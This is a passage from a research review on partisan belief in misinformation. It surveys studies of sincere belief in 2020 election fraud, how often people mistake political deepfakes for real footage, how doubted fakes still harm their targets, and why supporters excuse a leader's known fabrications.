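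Graham and Yair also invented a way to avoid basing payments on disputed facts. Trump's allies were predicting that proof of fraud would keep him in office or return him to it, so the researchers let people bet on whether he would be president on a given date. Respondents chose one of two tickets for a prize draw, and only the ticket with the correct prediction could win. The table shows the results for Republicans.

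| Check on sincerity | Ordinary question | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Request to be honest (belief in decisive fraud, 0 to 1) | 0.404 | 0.399 |
| Same request, plus a remark that some people answer insincerely | 0.404 | 0.423 |
| List experiment (Biden won only because of fraud) | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| First asked how much fraud there was (0 to 1) | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| First asked if electing Biden was the right decision (0 to 1) | 0.506 | 0.514 |
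| November 2020 bet (Trump president on January 21) | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| July 2021 bet (Trump reinstated by the end of August) | 14.9% | 14.5% |

Only the November 2020 bet produced a statistically significant change, which implies that about a fifth of the Republicans who predicted Trump would stay in office did not really expect him to. Graham and Yair concluded that nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud claim sincerely believed it. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), added a third honesty prompt and reached the same conclusion. Fahey (2022), in *The Big Lie*, likewise found that prompting Republicans to be accurate did not reduce their false beliefs about the election.

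Some of these checks are weaker than others. The list experiment has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a fair amount of insincerity. If each draw had a single winner, a ticket was worth at most about ten cents, which a committed supporter might be willing to give up. The bets were also on Trump's return to office, and someone could sincerely believe in the fraud without expecting the courts to act on it. The conclusion is persuasive mainly because such different methods produced similar results.

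About half of the sincere believers were confident that the claim was true, and the other half found it plausible without being fully convinced. These surveys cannot establish that Trump's statements caused the belief, because nobody randomly assigned Americans to hear them.

### How much of the partisan gap is insincere?

Early studies suggested that a large part of the partisan gap in answers to factual questions was insincere. Malka and Adelman describe two experiments by Bullock and colleagues, who asked factual questions on which the parties differed slightly. In one, the chance of a prize for correct answers cut the average gap from 11.8% of the scale to 5.3%. In the other, payment for correct answers cut it from 14.5% to 5.8%, and then to 2.8% when people could also earn money for admitting that they didn't know. Prior, Sood and Khanna also found reductions, and called such results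 "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". If partisans privately know the facts, they can still use them when they vote.

Malka and Adelman think this conclusion is too strong. The early questions mostly concerned obscure statistics, on which few people had firm views. When Peterson and Iyengar paid for answers on disputed subjects, such as illegal voting and climate change, the gaps shrank by about a third. Payment did not narrow the gaps on COVID-19. Paying people who say they don't know may also discourage honest guesses, which would make sincere partisan beliefs look like cheerleading.

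In the second study by Prior and colleagues, payment cut partisan bias from 9.9% to 3.8% when the questions about the economy had no political cue. When the questions mentioned that George W. Bush was president, payment made no difference. His name may have led people to rely sincerely on their opinion of him, or it may have made them value a loyal answer more than the money. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the same uncertainty applies to the effect of Trump's name in 2015.

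The best overall estimate lies between the two positions. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a 2026 review in which Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 survey questions. On average, methods for encouraging sincere answers reduced the measured gap between the parties by about 25%. If the same share of the 1.5-point rise in 2015 were insincere, about 1.1 points of real belief would remain. This is a rough guide at best, because the review measured gaps between parties, not the effect of adding a leader's name.

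The average also hides large differences between topics. In *Trump's Big Lie*, Graham argues that polls exaggerate belief in misinformation on most issues, partly because many people guess, but that the claim of fraud in the 2020 election is a rare confirmed exception. Supporters may not believe a leader's latest video as sincerely as many of them believed his account of that election.

More recent work suggests that people tend to believe the partisan answers they give in surveys. In spring 2025, Graham offered some of his more than 2,800 respondents $2 for correctly predicting economic figures that the government had not yet released. Dolan (2025) reported in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that they spent more time on their answers, but the gap between the parties narrowed only from 0.44 to 0.38 standard deviations, which was not statistically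 significant. During the 2020 election, Garrett, Bond and Nisbet tested people with political falsehoods they had invented, so nobody could have heard them before. Respondents who were just supporting their side should have claimed to know and believe the ones that hurt the other party. Northwestern's CCPP reported in *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?* that this was relatively rare, although partisan bias grew as Election Day approached and faded afterwards.

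Malka and Adelman also doubt that insincere answers are as harmless as the early studies implied, because the loyalty that makes someone misreport a fact in a survey can also guide their vote. They cite an experiment by Robbett and Matthews, who paid everyone for correct answers to political questions. When each person's own answer determined the payment, the parties differed by about 5 percentage points. When a group voted on the answer, so that one person's choice rarely mattered, much as in a real election, the gap was about 13 points.

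## Do people take fabricated images and videos for real, and does disbelief protect the target?

The 2015 experiment on Trump's name tested single sentences. A direct test for fabricated content would show people an AI-made video with or without a leader's name, and measure separately whether they think it is authentic, believe its claim and tolerate it. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this. Existing studies use AI-fabricated media from other sources. They show how often people mistake a fake for real footage, and that a fake can damage its target even when viewers doubt it.

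### The closest experiments

Two studies tested endorsements of misleading posts, but the endorsers were ordinary social media users, not political leaders. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (2022) tested a political deepfake, a video in which AI makes a real person appear to say something they never said, on 1,244 people in the Netherlands. The false message appeared on its own, with a citizen's endorsement, or with a citizen casting doubt on it. People found the deepfake less credible than authentic news on the same topic, and it persuaded them no more than a text version did. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) used genuine footage taken out of context, in experiments with 874 and 733 people. These posts could mislead people and damage the targeted politician when other users endorsed them.

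An endorsement can therefore matter, at least for misused genuine footage. But a stranger's approval is a poor proxy for a president's, because viewers have no loyalty to the stranger and don't know how reliable his posts are. The sharer also seems to matter outside the laboratory. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that commenters on alleged and actual deepfakes in Sudan often cited the source's reputation as a reason for distrust.

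A poll came closer in one respect, because it used a leader's own posts. In October 2025, YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* (2025) showed 1,091 Americans three AI videos that Trump had posted, and 70% disapproved of his posting the jet video. All the respondents knew that Trump had posted the videos, so the poll could not isolate the effect of his name. It also measured tolerance of the posts rather than whether people believed the videos were real.

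### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need at least four versions of each post. In the first, the leader shares the video. In the second, an ordinary account shares it, and in the third, it appears with no name attached. In the fourth, the leader makes the same claim only in words. Comparing the first two would separate the effect of the leader's endorsement from the effect of anyone's endorsement. Comparing the first and fourth would show how much the video adds to the effect of the leader's claim.

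A further group should see no post, to provide a baseline for opinions of the target. One experiment in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* is a useful model. A voiceover either bolstered or undermined the credibility of a witness in a deepfake, with or without an earlier warning that the video was fake. A control group only read a description of the incident. A direct test could use the same structure but vary the credibility of the person sharing the video instead of the person in it.

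Participants should also rate some genuine videos. Otherwise, opponents who reject all of the leader's fakes would seem good at spotting them, even though they might reject anything he posts. Democrats in the 2015 experiment did something like this when they marked down his true statements.

The tolerance questions have to come last, because asking whether it is acceptable to share a fake tells people that they may just have seen one. The researchers would know which videos were fake, so they could pay for correct answers about authenticity and see whether answers given out of loyalty disappeared. Payment might also make people look more closely than they would on a phone, so only a randomly chosen half should be offered it.

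Choosing the videos is difficult. If researchers use ones that the leader really shared, many participants will recognise them. Within four days of Trump posting the jet video, 36% of Americans told YouGov they had seen it. Some of them would know he had posted it even if the researchers removed his name, which would make the effect of his sharing it look smaller than it is. If researchers make a new video, they have to pretend that a real politician shared it and correct that impression afterwards.

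The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 40% of a leader's supporters think a video is genuine when an ordinary account shares it, and 45% do when the leader shares it. Researchers would need about 1,500 supporters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The table shows how to interpret some possible results. Each row compares supporters who saw the leader's post with supporters who saw the same video from an ordinary account.

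| Authenticity belief | Claim belief | Tolerance | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | No change | Supporters take his post as evidence that the footage is real, and probably believe the message because of it. |
| No change | Higher | No change | They trust what he says about the subject but not the pictures he uses. |
| No change | No change | Higher | He convinces nobody, but they excuse the fake because it is his. |
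| Lower | No change | Higher | They take his name as a sign that the video is a meme, and they excuse it. |
| No change | No change | No change | His post matters only because more people see it. |

### How often people mistake a fake for real footage

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) report the largest test in which no one endorsed the content. They made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and tested them on 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020.

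In the first experiment, participants scrolled through a feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Most feeds also contained either an ordinary attack advertisement or an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a sketch by an impersonator. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024), the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The deepfake made people feel more negative about Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, text or attack advertisement did.

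The same people then tried to pick out the fakes among eight news clips, and their success depended heavily on the clip. Only 21% identified a short deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. Participants who knew the most about politics judged about five of the eight clips correctly, compared with the four they would have got right on average by guessing.

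Viewers seem to have considered mainly whether the event was likely, and only secondarily whether the picture looked right. That works well against a fake resignation but does not protect against a fake of an ordinary, plausible event.

It also leads people to reject genuine footage. In one real clip, a microphone caught Barack Obama suggesting to the Russian president that they could make a deal after the election. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to accept a real clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, by 81% to 58%. Party affected judgments of the genuine clips more than judgments of the deepfakes.

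Barari and colleagues attribute these gaps to motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to reject what they don't want to believe. That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment did not separate it from the effects of people's prior beliefs and memories. A Democrat who sincerely thought Obama would never say such a thing had a reason to doubt the clip, and some Republicans may have accepted it because they remembered it from the news. Either way, when a politician dismisses a real recording as fake, many of his supporters will already be inclined to agree.

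### Better fakes

Deepfakes have become much easier to make since 2020. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a June 2026 Utah Valley University study by Amacher, Banner and colleagues, students made the videos with publicly available tools. The 632 participants, a politically representative sample of Americans, each watched one short video arguing for or against a fictional ballot measure on housing. Some watched a real video and others an AI-generated version of it. Participants gave their opinions and rated the speaker before anyone mentioned deepfakes.

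When the researchers then asked whether the video was real, 58.7% of the people who had seen an AI version said it was, 16.4% correctly called it a deepfake, and the rest were unsure. Detection rates for Democrats, Republicans and independents all fell between 15% and 19%. Confident people were no more accurate. Among those who were very or extremely sure of their answer about an AI video, 58% were wrong and 16% were right.

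Even the 16.4% probably overstates how many people could recognize a deepfake. Across both kinds of video, 19.3% of participants guessed "deepfake". If the two groups were about the same size, roughly 22% of those who watched a real video called it fake, compared with 16.4% of those who watched a deepfake. The participants seem to have been guessing, with a strong tendency to guess "real".

The study's other main claim, that the deepfakes changed opinions as effectively as real videos, is weaker. Amacher and colleagues measured how far each person's answer moved but ignored the direction, so someone who became more supportive of the measure after watching a video against it would count as influenced. They also had no group that answered twice without seeing a video. Some people change their answers whenever a survey repeats a question, and the study cannot show that either kind of video had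 an effect beyond that.

The rise from 42% deceived in 2020 to 58.7% in 2026 doesn't measure technical progress, because the two studies used different content and different questions. Viewers have much less reason to suspect an argument about housing than a scandal about a famous senator. The better evidence of progress is that viewers in 2026 could not tell a fake video from a real one of the same argument.

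Still images show a similar link between realism and belief. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real photographs, all on non-political subjects such as animals and natural disasters. Participants rated how realistic each picture looked, how much evidence it gave for the headline and, later, how much they believed the headline. On scales from 0 to 10, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more.

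These figures are correlations, because Guo and colleagues did not show more and less realistic versions of the same scene. People may have rated a picture as realistic partly because the event in it seemed likely. If so, some of the 0.36 reflects plausibility rather than image quality. After participants read that a headline was false, belief fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and rated realism no longer predicted belief.

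Better tools can fix unnatural lips and voices but can't make an absurd event plausible, so they matter most for fakes of undramatic, believable events, like the White House's arrest photograph.

### Doubted videos that still do damage

It would be natural to conclude that implausible fakes are harmless because viewers reject them. Several experiments suggest otherwise.

Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues tested this over several days in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times in 2021 (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake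 made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appearing to give an extreme speech against immigration.

In both countries, people found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching the fakes. The fakes did not change broader political views, and Americans who saw the Pelosi video did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Watching the Pelosi video twice lowered opinions of her further without making the video more believable. In both countries, opinions of the politicians had mostly recovered by the end of the week.

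Supporters of the two politicians reacted most strongly. Opponents had already given such low ratings that they had little room to go lower, so the difference doesn't mean that supporters are more gullible.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) compared a deepfake with simpler methods. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians each saw one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, based on a real interview about the importance of Christian values in Europe. One group saw the interview clip with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these groups saw the original clip, and another saw a cheapfake, a video altered with ordinary editing tools, which included audio from other interviews. The third saw a deepfake, made with a phone app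 and a voice imitator, in which she said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome.

All scores in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. False belief is how strongly people agreed that von der Leyen favours prioritising Christian refugees, and integrity is how honest and fair they thought she was.

| Post | Credibility of the post | False belief | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
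| Real video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and overall average both imply 2.73.)

People rated the deepfake the least credible post, yet those who saw it held the false belief more strongly than those who saw the real post, and rated von der Leyen's integrity lower. The cheapfake also increased the false belief. A further analysis found no sign that the effect on belief depended on how credible people thought the post was.

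The effects are small. The deepfake moved the average viewer from mild disagreement to uncertainty, around the scale's midpoint of 4. It had no detectable effect on three other false beliefs, such as that European Union rules give special benefits to refugees from Christian countries. Weikmann and colleagues argue that the effect came from hearing and seeing her say the words. But the false caption alone produced a score of 3.87, which is not significantly different from the deepfake's 4.01, so the text may account for much of the effect.

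Their measure of credibility also combines two of the beliefs that a direct test would separate. It averages answers about whether the post was "authentic" and whether it was "factually correct", so a viewer who thought the video was fake but the claim was true would get a middling score, and so would someone who was unsure about both.

Outrageous fabrications may do more damage than plausible ones, even though they are less believable. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Participants found the plausible one much more credible, but the implausible ones hurt the politician more. Participants who did better on a test of analytical thinking rated the deepfakes less credible, and *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research,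 describes the same tendency in other studies. But if damage doesn't depend on credibility, being good at spotting fakes may do little to protect the target.

Even if viewers give a fake a low rating on average, a few may have believed it and caused the whole drop in the average integrity score. In the Austrian experiment, the effect on those few would have to be very large. The deepfake lowered the average score by 0.52 points. If only one viewer in five had changed their mind, each would have had to lower their score by 2.6 points, from about 4.1 to 1.5.

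Stronger evidence comes from people who said they knew the video was fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three preregistered experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to admit guilt. According to Clark and Lewandowsky in *Seeing is Believing*, the clip in the first two shows a fictional local politician talking in a bar. Participants who were told beforehand that the video was a deepfake were still influenced by it when judging his guilt, though less. The video influenced even those who said they believed the warning and knew it was fake. This subset was not random, since people who accept warnings may differ from those who don't. The third experiment found much the same result with a different kind of story and video-making technique.

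### When fact-checks repair the damage

Experiments disagree about whether a correction restores the target's reputation. Hameleers and colleagues showed some participants a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not improve their opinion of the politician. In Dan's experiment with 2,085 participants (*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, 2025), fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made participants less inclined to vote for him or her. Cheapfakes and deepfakes did similar harm. A journalistic fact-check then greatly reduced the damage, and in some cases removed it.

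The most likely reason for the difference is that Dan used a fictional politician, as Weikmann and colleagues point out. Participants knew nothing else about this person, so a fact-check that disproved the scandal removed their only reason for a low opinion. People who watched the Pelosi video already had opinions and feelings about her, and the fact-check dealt only with the video. The content also differed. A correction can settle whether an accusation of corruption is true, but a radical speech might leave people with unease that no fact addresses. Nobody has yet tested known and unknown politicians with the same fake and the same fact-check, so this explanation is a guess.

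Experiments on text have also produced conflicting results. Dan found that text-only fakes did not cause substantial damage, while Barari and colleagues found text about as credible as video. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) falls in between. Its 443 participants saw homemade fake scandals about Irish politicians as video, audio or text. The targets included Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The videos gave some people false memories and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

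### Why disbelief might not be enough

Weikmann and colleagues suggest an explanation based on memory. People build their memories from many sources, including conversations, films and photographs, and often remember the content but forget where it came from. A related idea is the sleeper effect, in which a message from an unreliable source persuades people later, once they have forgotten that the source was unreliable.

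The timing doesn't fit this account very well. The Austrian participants answered within minutes, before they had much chance to forget. If forgetting were the cause, the damage should also grow over the following days, but in the American and Dutch experiments it faded. Those experiments tracked opinions of the politician, not false beliefs about them, so the sleeper effect might still apply to beliefs.

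Another possibility is that viewers come to associate a face with something unpleasant, whether or not they believe the footage. This fits the results better because it would explain why the more outrageous deepfakes hurt their target more, why a second viewing deepened the damage to Pelosi without making the video more credible, and why views about the Capitol riot didn't change. It would also explain why a fact-check can change what people believe but not how they feel. However, none of these experiments tested the association directly.

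A third explanation, which doesn't require any error, is that a viewer may decide the video is fake but that the politician probably holds roughly those views, perhaps because nobody would bother to fake something out of character. Von der Leyen had spoken about Christian values, so a viewer could reject the footage and still find the claim slightly more believable. This can't account for the Pelosi case, where the fake speech contradicted everything people knew about her, so more than one process is probably involved.

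### What changes when a leader is the one sharing

None of the experiments on damage to the target showed participants a fake shared by a political leader, and their results do not transfer easily to that case. When a leader posts a fake attacking an opponent, most of his followers already dislike the target. If they respond as Pelosi's opponents did, their opinion of the target will hardly change. The target's own supporters have more room to lower their opinion, but they are also the most likely to distrust the leader. His name might make them more certain that the video is fake, but in these experiments such certainty only partly protected the target.

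Few Americans had an opinion of Nekima Levy Armstrong before the White House posted its altered photograph of her arrest. She is more like the fictional politicians in these experiments than like Pelosi, so the image could have done her more harm, but a fact-check might also have undone more of that harm.

The effect of repetition is also unknown. The fading Petrova describes happened after people saw the video once or twice in a survey, with nothing to remind them of it afterwards. A president's post is likely to reappear for days in news reports, replies and jokes, including reports that call it fake. If each viewing adds to the damage whether or not people believe the video, those reports could also harm the target.

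The experiments also tested only fakes that made their target look bad. Much of what Trump shares makes him look good, including the images of him as pope and as a fighter pilot. If a video that people know is fake can lower their opinion of Pelosi, a flattering one might raise their opinion of the leader who posts it.

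## Why do people excuse a fabrication they know to be false?

People who can see that a leader's video is fake may still think the leader was entitled to post it. In YouGov's poll, about three in ten Americans did not disapprove of Trump posting the jet video, although few are likely to have thought it was real. Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for this tolerance. They tested these explanations on ordinary false statements by politicians and on false news headlines, so applying the results to AI images is an inference.

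### The "deeper truth" defence

In *When Truth Trumps Facts*, Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024) argue that many voters show "moral flexibility". They demand factual accuracy from politicians they oppose, but let politicians they support say false things that express a "truth" they care about. This differs from factual flexibility, which is mistaking a favoured politician's falsehood for fact.

*When facts don't matter* (Kim, 2024) draws on six online surveys of more than 3,900 American voters between 2018 and 2023. Participants read a politician's divisive statement and a note that a third-party fact-checker had found it non-factual. In one survey, the statement was Trump's claim that criminals and "unknown Middle Easterners" had joined a caravan of migrants heading for the US border. Participants then said whether the statement rested on objective evidence or subjective impressions, whether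 it was true, and whether it was more important for it to be based on evidence or "to send the right message about American priorities".

Trump's supporters treated evidence and truth as different things in the five surveys that used his statements, according to MIT Sloan's *Flexible morals* (2024). On average, they rated the statements slightly below the middle of a 7-point scale for objective evidence, about one point higher than non-supporters did. They gave the statements an average of 5.2 for truth, compared with 2.2 among non-supporters.

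Democrats did the same for their own politicians. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made a misleading claim about deaths from police brutality, Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to judge it by its message (2.13 versus 3.53, with lower scores favouring the message). If the scale ran from 1 to 7, even the Republicans leaned slightly towards the message. Another survey used Joe Biden's false statement that COVID-19 vaccines stopped people from spreading the disease. One Biden voter acknowledged that no vaccine can completely prevent spread, but defended him for encouraging Americans "to do what was morally correct and patriotic". Overall, the pattern was slightly stronger among Republicans.

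Answers to the question about truth are hard to interpret. A participant who called the caravan claim true might have meant that it expressed a legitimate worry about the border, or might have distrusted the fact-checker, which is claim belief rather than tolerance. Answers to the question about priorities are better evidence of tolerance because they show which standard people think should apply.

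Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen was an exception, because people don't need a deeper truth to excuse a statement they take to be literally true. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements* that 2016 Trump voters surveyed in 2021 tended to say the claim rested on objective evidence. That agrees with Graham and Yair's finding that most Republicans who endorsed the claim sincerely believed it.

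Davis lists several limits that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their samples were not nationally representative, and their measure of moral flexibility was new. They also studied only one kind of misinformation, in which a partisan politician openly disregards the facts while appealing to a divisive grievance.

The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest fits that description fairly well. A supporter could concede that she never wept and still say that the picture expresses something true about people who disrupt church services. This defence may be easier to make for a picture than for a sentence, because a supporter can call a false picture an illustration but has to explain away the wording of a false sentence. None of the six surveys tested that possibility.

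### Which falsehoods partisans excuse

In *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why* (2022), Galak and Critcher found that people's willingness to excuse a falsehood from their own side depends heavily on its content. They invented a New Mexico state legislator called Steve Wooley and made him a Democrat for some participants and a Republican for others. All participants read a mocked-up newspaper page reporting that he had said something false. They then rated, from −3 to +3, how likely his statement was to be true, how likely he was to believe it, and how justifiable it was for him to make it.

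Partisans were more likely to think that their own politician was right, or at least honestly mistaken. Galak and Critcher therefore adjusted the justifiability ratings for answers to the other two questions, to see how much leniency remained among people who agreed about what he had done. The table shows the adjusted ratings for falsehoods that supported a policy.

| Policy issues | Wooley's party | Rating from his own side | Rating from the other side |
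|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, minimum wage, school vouchers (1,839 people) | Republican | −0.13 | −0.94 |
| | Democrat | −0.22 | −0.75 |
| Gun control, affirmative action (746 people, about half of whom read a policy falsehood) | Republican | −0.22 | −1.45 |
| | Democrat | −0.92 | −1.38 |

In most of these ratings, opponents condemned the falsehood and Wooley's own side treated it as close to neutral. The adjustment understates his side's leniency, since in the unadjusted averages across the experiments, his side rated the falsehoods as slightly more justifiable than not.

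In the experiments on guns and affirmative action, the other participants read that Wooley had invented a detail of his past to suggest a personal connection to the issue. His party did not significantly affect how they judged this lie. A later experiment with 3,781 people tested a falsehood designed to keep opponents from voting. In it, Wooley tweeted on election day that queues in downtown Albuquerque, where most voters favoured the other party, were four hours long and that anyone not already in line would be too late. His own side was still more lenient than his opponents, but the partisan bias was only about 40% as large as for a policy falsehood about guns.

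Galak and Critcher attribute people's willingness to excuse a known fabrication to "partisan trustworthiness", the sense that their own party can rely on a politician and the other party can't. In an experiment with 713 people, participants from both parties agreed that Wooley's party could trust him more than its opponents could, but only members of his own party counted this in his favour. The more strongly they held this view of him, the more they excused the falsehood and expected him to behave well in ordinary life, such as by returning a lost item. These results are correlations, because Galak and Critcher did not vary how trustworthy he seemed.

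In the immigration experiment, half of the participants read that Wooley was an ordinary citizen, and this did not change the partisan pattern. People may therefore excuse a falsehood because it helps their side, regardless of who tells it. But participants had never heard of Wooley, and people might be more lenient toward a president they have supported for a decade.

If the findings carry over to AI images, supporters should be most willing to excuse fakes that advance their party's policies, such as the arrest photograph, which the White House used to promote law enforcement. They should be less forgiving of a fake video about closed polling stations, or a realistic picture of the leader carrying out a rescue that never happened. Two differences make this prediction uncertain. The arrest photograph humiliated a named private person, which Wooley's false statements did not do. Wooley also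 meant people to believe his invented past, whereas nobody was supposed to believe that Trump was the pope.

### Falsehoods that could have been true

People also judge a falsehood less harshly if they can imagine circumstances in which it would have been true (Effron, 2018). According to the summary in *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2020), imagining such circumstances makes people more likely to excuse a blatant falsehood and to tell one themselves. For example, a Trump supporter who knows that the 2017 inauguration crowd was small might see the claim that it was large as less of a lie after imagining that better weather would have filled the Mall.

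Neuroscience News' *Lies That 'Might' Eventually Come True Seem Less Unethical* reports that, in later experiments, people of both parties were also less likely to call a false statement unethical after imagining how it might come true. This was because they were more likely to think its broader meaning was true. The finding links Effron's work to Kim and colleagues', since imagining how a false claim might come true seems to be one way of finding a deeper truth in it.

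AI video could strengthen the effect by showing viewers what they would otherwise have to imagine. When Trump posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested, supporters who wanted Obama prosecuted did not have to picture the arrest. They might have excused the video as a preview of something that ought to happen. Researchers could test this by giving people the same false claim in three forms: as plain text, as text with a request to imagine it coming true, and as an AI video labelled as fake. If people excuse the video at least as readily as the text with the request, the video probably works in the same way.

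Asking people to think carefully before judging did not reduce the effect of imagining the future. Asking them to list reasons why sharing a headline would be ethical or unethical may work better. *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines* reports five experiments with 2,509 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants who listed such reasons became less willing to share false news, even when it was already flagged as false. The two results are compatible, because a general request for careful thought leaves people free to think of more excuses, while the listing exercise makes them consider whether sharing is right. The experiments also measured different things, and someone can decide not to share a post but still see nothing wrong with a leader sharing it.

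### Familiarity

Repetition can make a falsehood seem more acceptable without making it more believable. In August 2018, Effron and Raj showed 138 Americans six false political headlines with photographs, four times each. They then told participants that fact-checkers had confirmed that none of the events had happened, and asked them to rate how unethical it would be to publish each of these six headlines and six new ones, mixed together, on a scale from 0 to 100.

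The familiar headlines averaged 66.4 and the new ones 70.4. Participants were also slightly more willing to "like" or share the familiar ones, and slightly less inclined to block an acquaintance who posted them. They did not find the familiar headlines more accurate (1.45 against 1.43 on a 4-point scale), so belief cannot explain the difference. In further experiments, seeing a headline once before was enough to make participants judge it less harshly.

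Effron and Raj suggest that a familiar claim feels true even to someone who knows it isn't. Another possible explanation is that people get angrier the first time they see something outrageous than the fifth. The change was small, at four points out of 100, and the average participant still condemned the familiar headlines.

Unlike the other routes to tolerance, this one does not seem to depend on loyalty. Headlines that suited a participant's politics had the same effect as headlines that didn't, although only 22 of the 138 participants in the first experiment were Republicans or leaned that way. If AI images work like these headlines, a president's critics would also gradually become less shocked by his fabrications, and news reports that reprint an image to condemn it would contribute.

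### Why an obvious liar can seem authentic

In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) argue that a falsehood can itself attract support, rather than just being overlooked for the sake of something else. They distinguish two kinds of lie. A "special-access" lie, such as Bill Clinton's denial of an affair, concerns facts that the speaker is in a position to know and the audience isn't. A "common-knowledge" lie concerns facts that anyone can check, and in the clearest cases the speaker knows that the audience knows it is false. Someone who tells a common-knowledge lie openly defies the norm of telling the truth, while someone who tells a special-access lie still presents himself as truthful.

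Voters who think that the political establishment has betrayed them may welcome a politician's defiance of its rules. By breaking them, he gives up any chance of the establishment's approval, which makes his commitment to his supporters more credible. According to Hahl and colleagues, this requires a "crisis of legitimacy", which can arise when a group feels that the establishment doesn't govern on its behalf, or when a formerly dominant group sees the establishment favouring newcomers.

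Two online experiments tested the theory using an invented student election, in which the main issue was a campus-wide ban on alcohol. The researchers made each participant feel part of one of two social groups, each with its own candidate. The candidate opposed to the ban either truthfully criticised the research behind it, or lied about that research and made a misogynistic remark. Participants in the other group never saw him as authentic. Those in his own group saw the lying version as authentic only when the scenario included a crisis of legitimacy. Because the lie and the misogynistic remark came together, this comparison cannot show how much of his appeal came from the lie.

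A survey after the 2016 presidential election found a similar combination of views among real voters. Trump had claimed that the Chinese invented the concept of climate change. Most of his supporters recognised that this was false, yet they considered him highly authentic.

The jet video resembles a common-knowledge lie, because Trump could expect everyone to know it was fake. Some supporters may have enjoyed it partly because it offended people they regard as the establishment. The arrest photograph was at first closer to a special-access lie, since most viewers had not seen the arrest and could not tell that the woman hadn't cried. Once reporters compared it with the original and White House staff promised more memes, it became common knowledge that the picture was false. On this theory, being caught need not hurt a leader among disaffected supporters, as long as he shows no embarrassment.

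The theory also implies that a liar's appeal should weaken once his own side is in power, because his supporters then have less reason to feel shut out. But Trump's supporters might still see the courts, universities and news media as a hostile establishment, so a fair test would have to measure how alienated they feel instead of inferring it from who holds office.

### "It's only a joke"

The joke defence works by denying that there was a lie. Hahl and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker presents as fact while knowing it is false. A joke doesn't present anything as fact, so someone who accepts the defence has no lie to excuse. Trump used this defence for the picture of himself as pope, and Mike Johnson used it for the jet video.

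The joke defence suits those two absurd items better than the realistic arrest photograph. But many people first heard of the photograph from reports that it was fake, often alongside the White House's comments about memes. The photograph could not have deceived them, and they may find the defence more plausible than it would seem to someone who had at first believed the picture.

Politicians often defend a fabrication as both a joke and an expression of a deeper truth, even though the two defences conflict. If an image is only a joke, it makes no claim that could be right, but if it expresses a truth, critics can reasonably ask whether the claim is accurate. Johnson used both defences when he said the jet video's satire made a point, and so did Kaelan Dorr when he mentioned crimes and memes together. Using both lets a defender answer objections to the image's accuracy by calling it humour,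 and objections to its cruelty by saying it concerns a serious crime.

The experiments by Kim, Galak, Effron and their colleagues used statements and headlines presented as factual, so they provide little evidence about how well the joke defence works. A study could show all participants the same AI image, tell them it is fake, and give separate groups the joke defence, the deeper-truth defence, both or neither.

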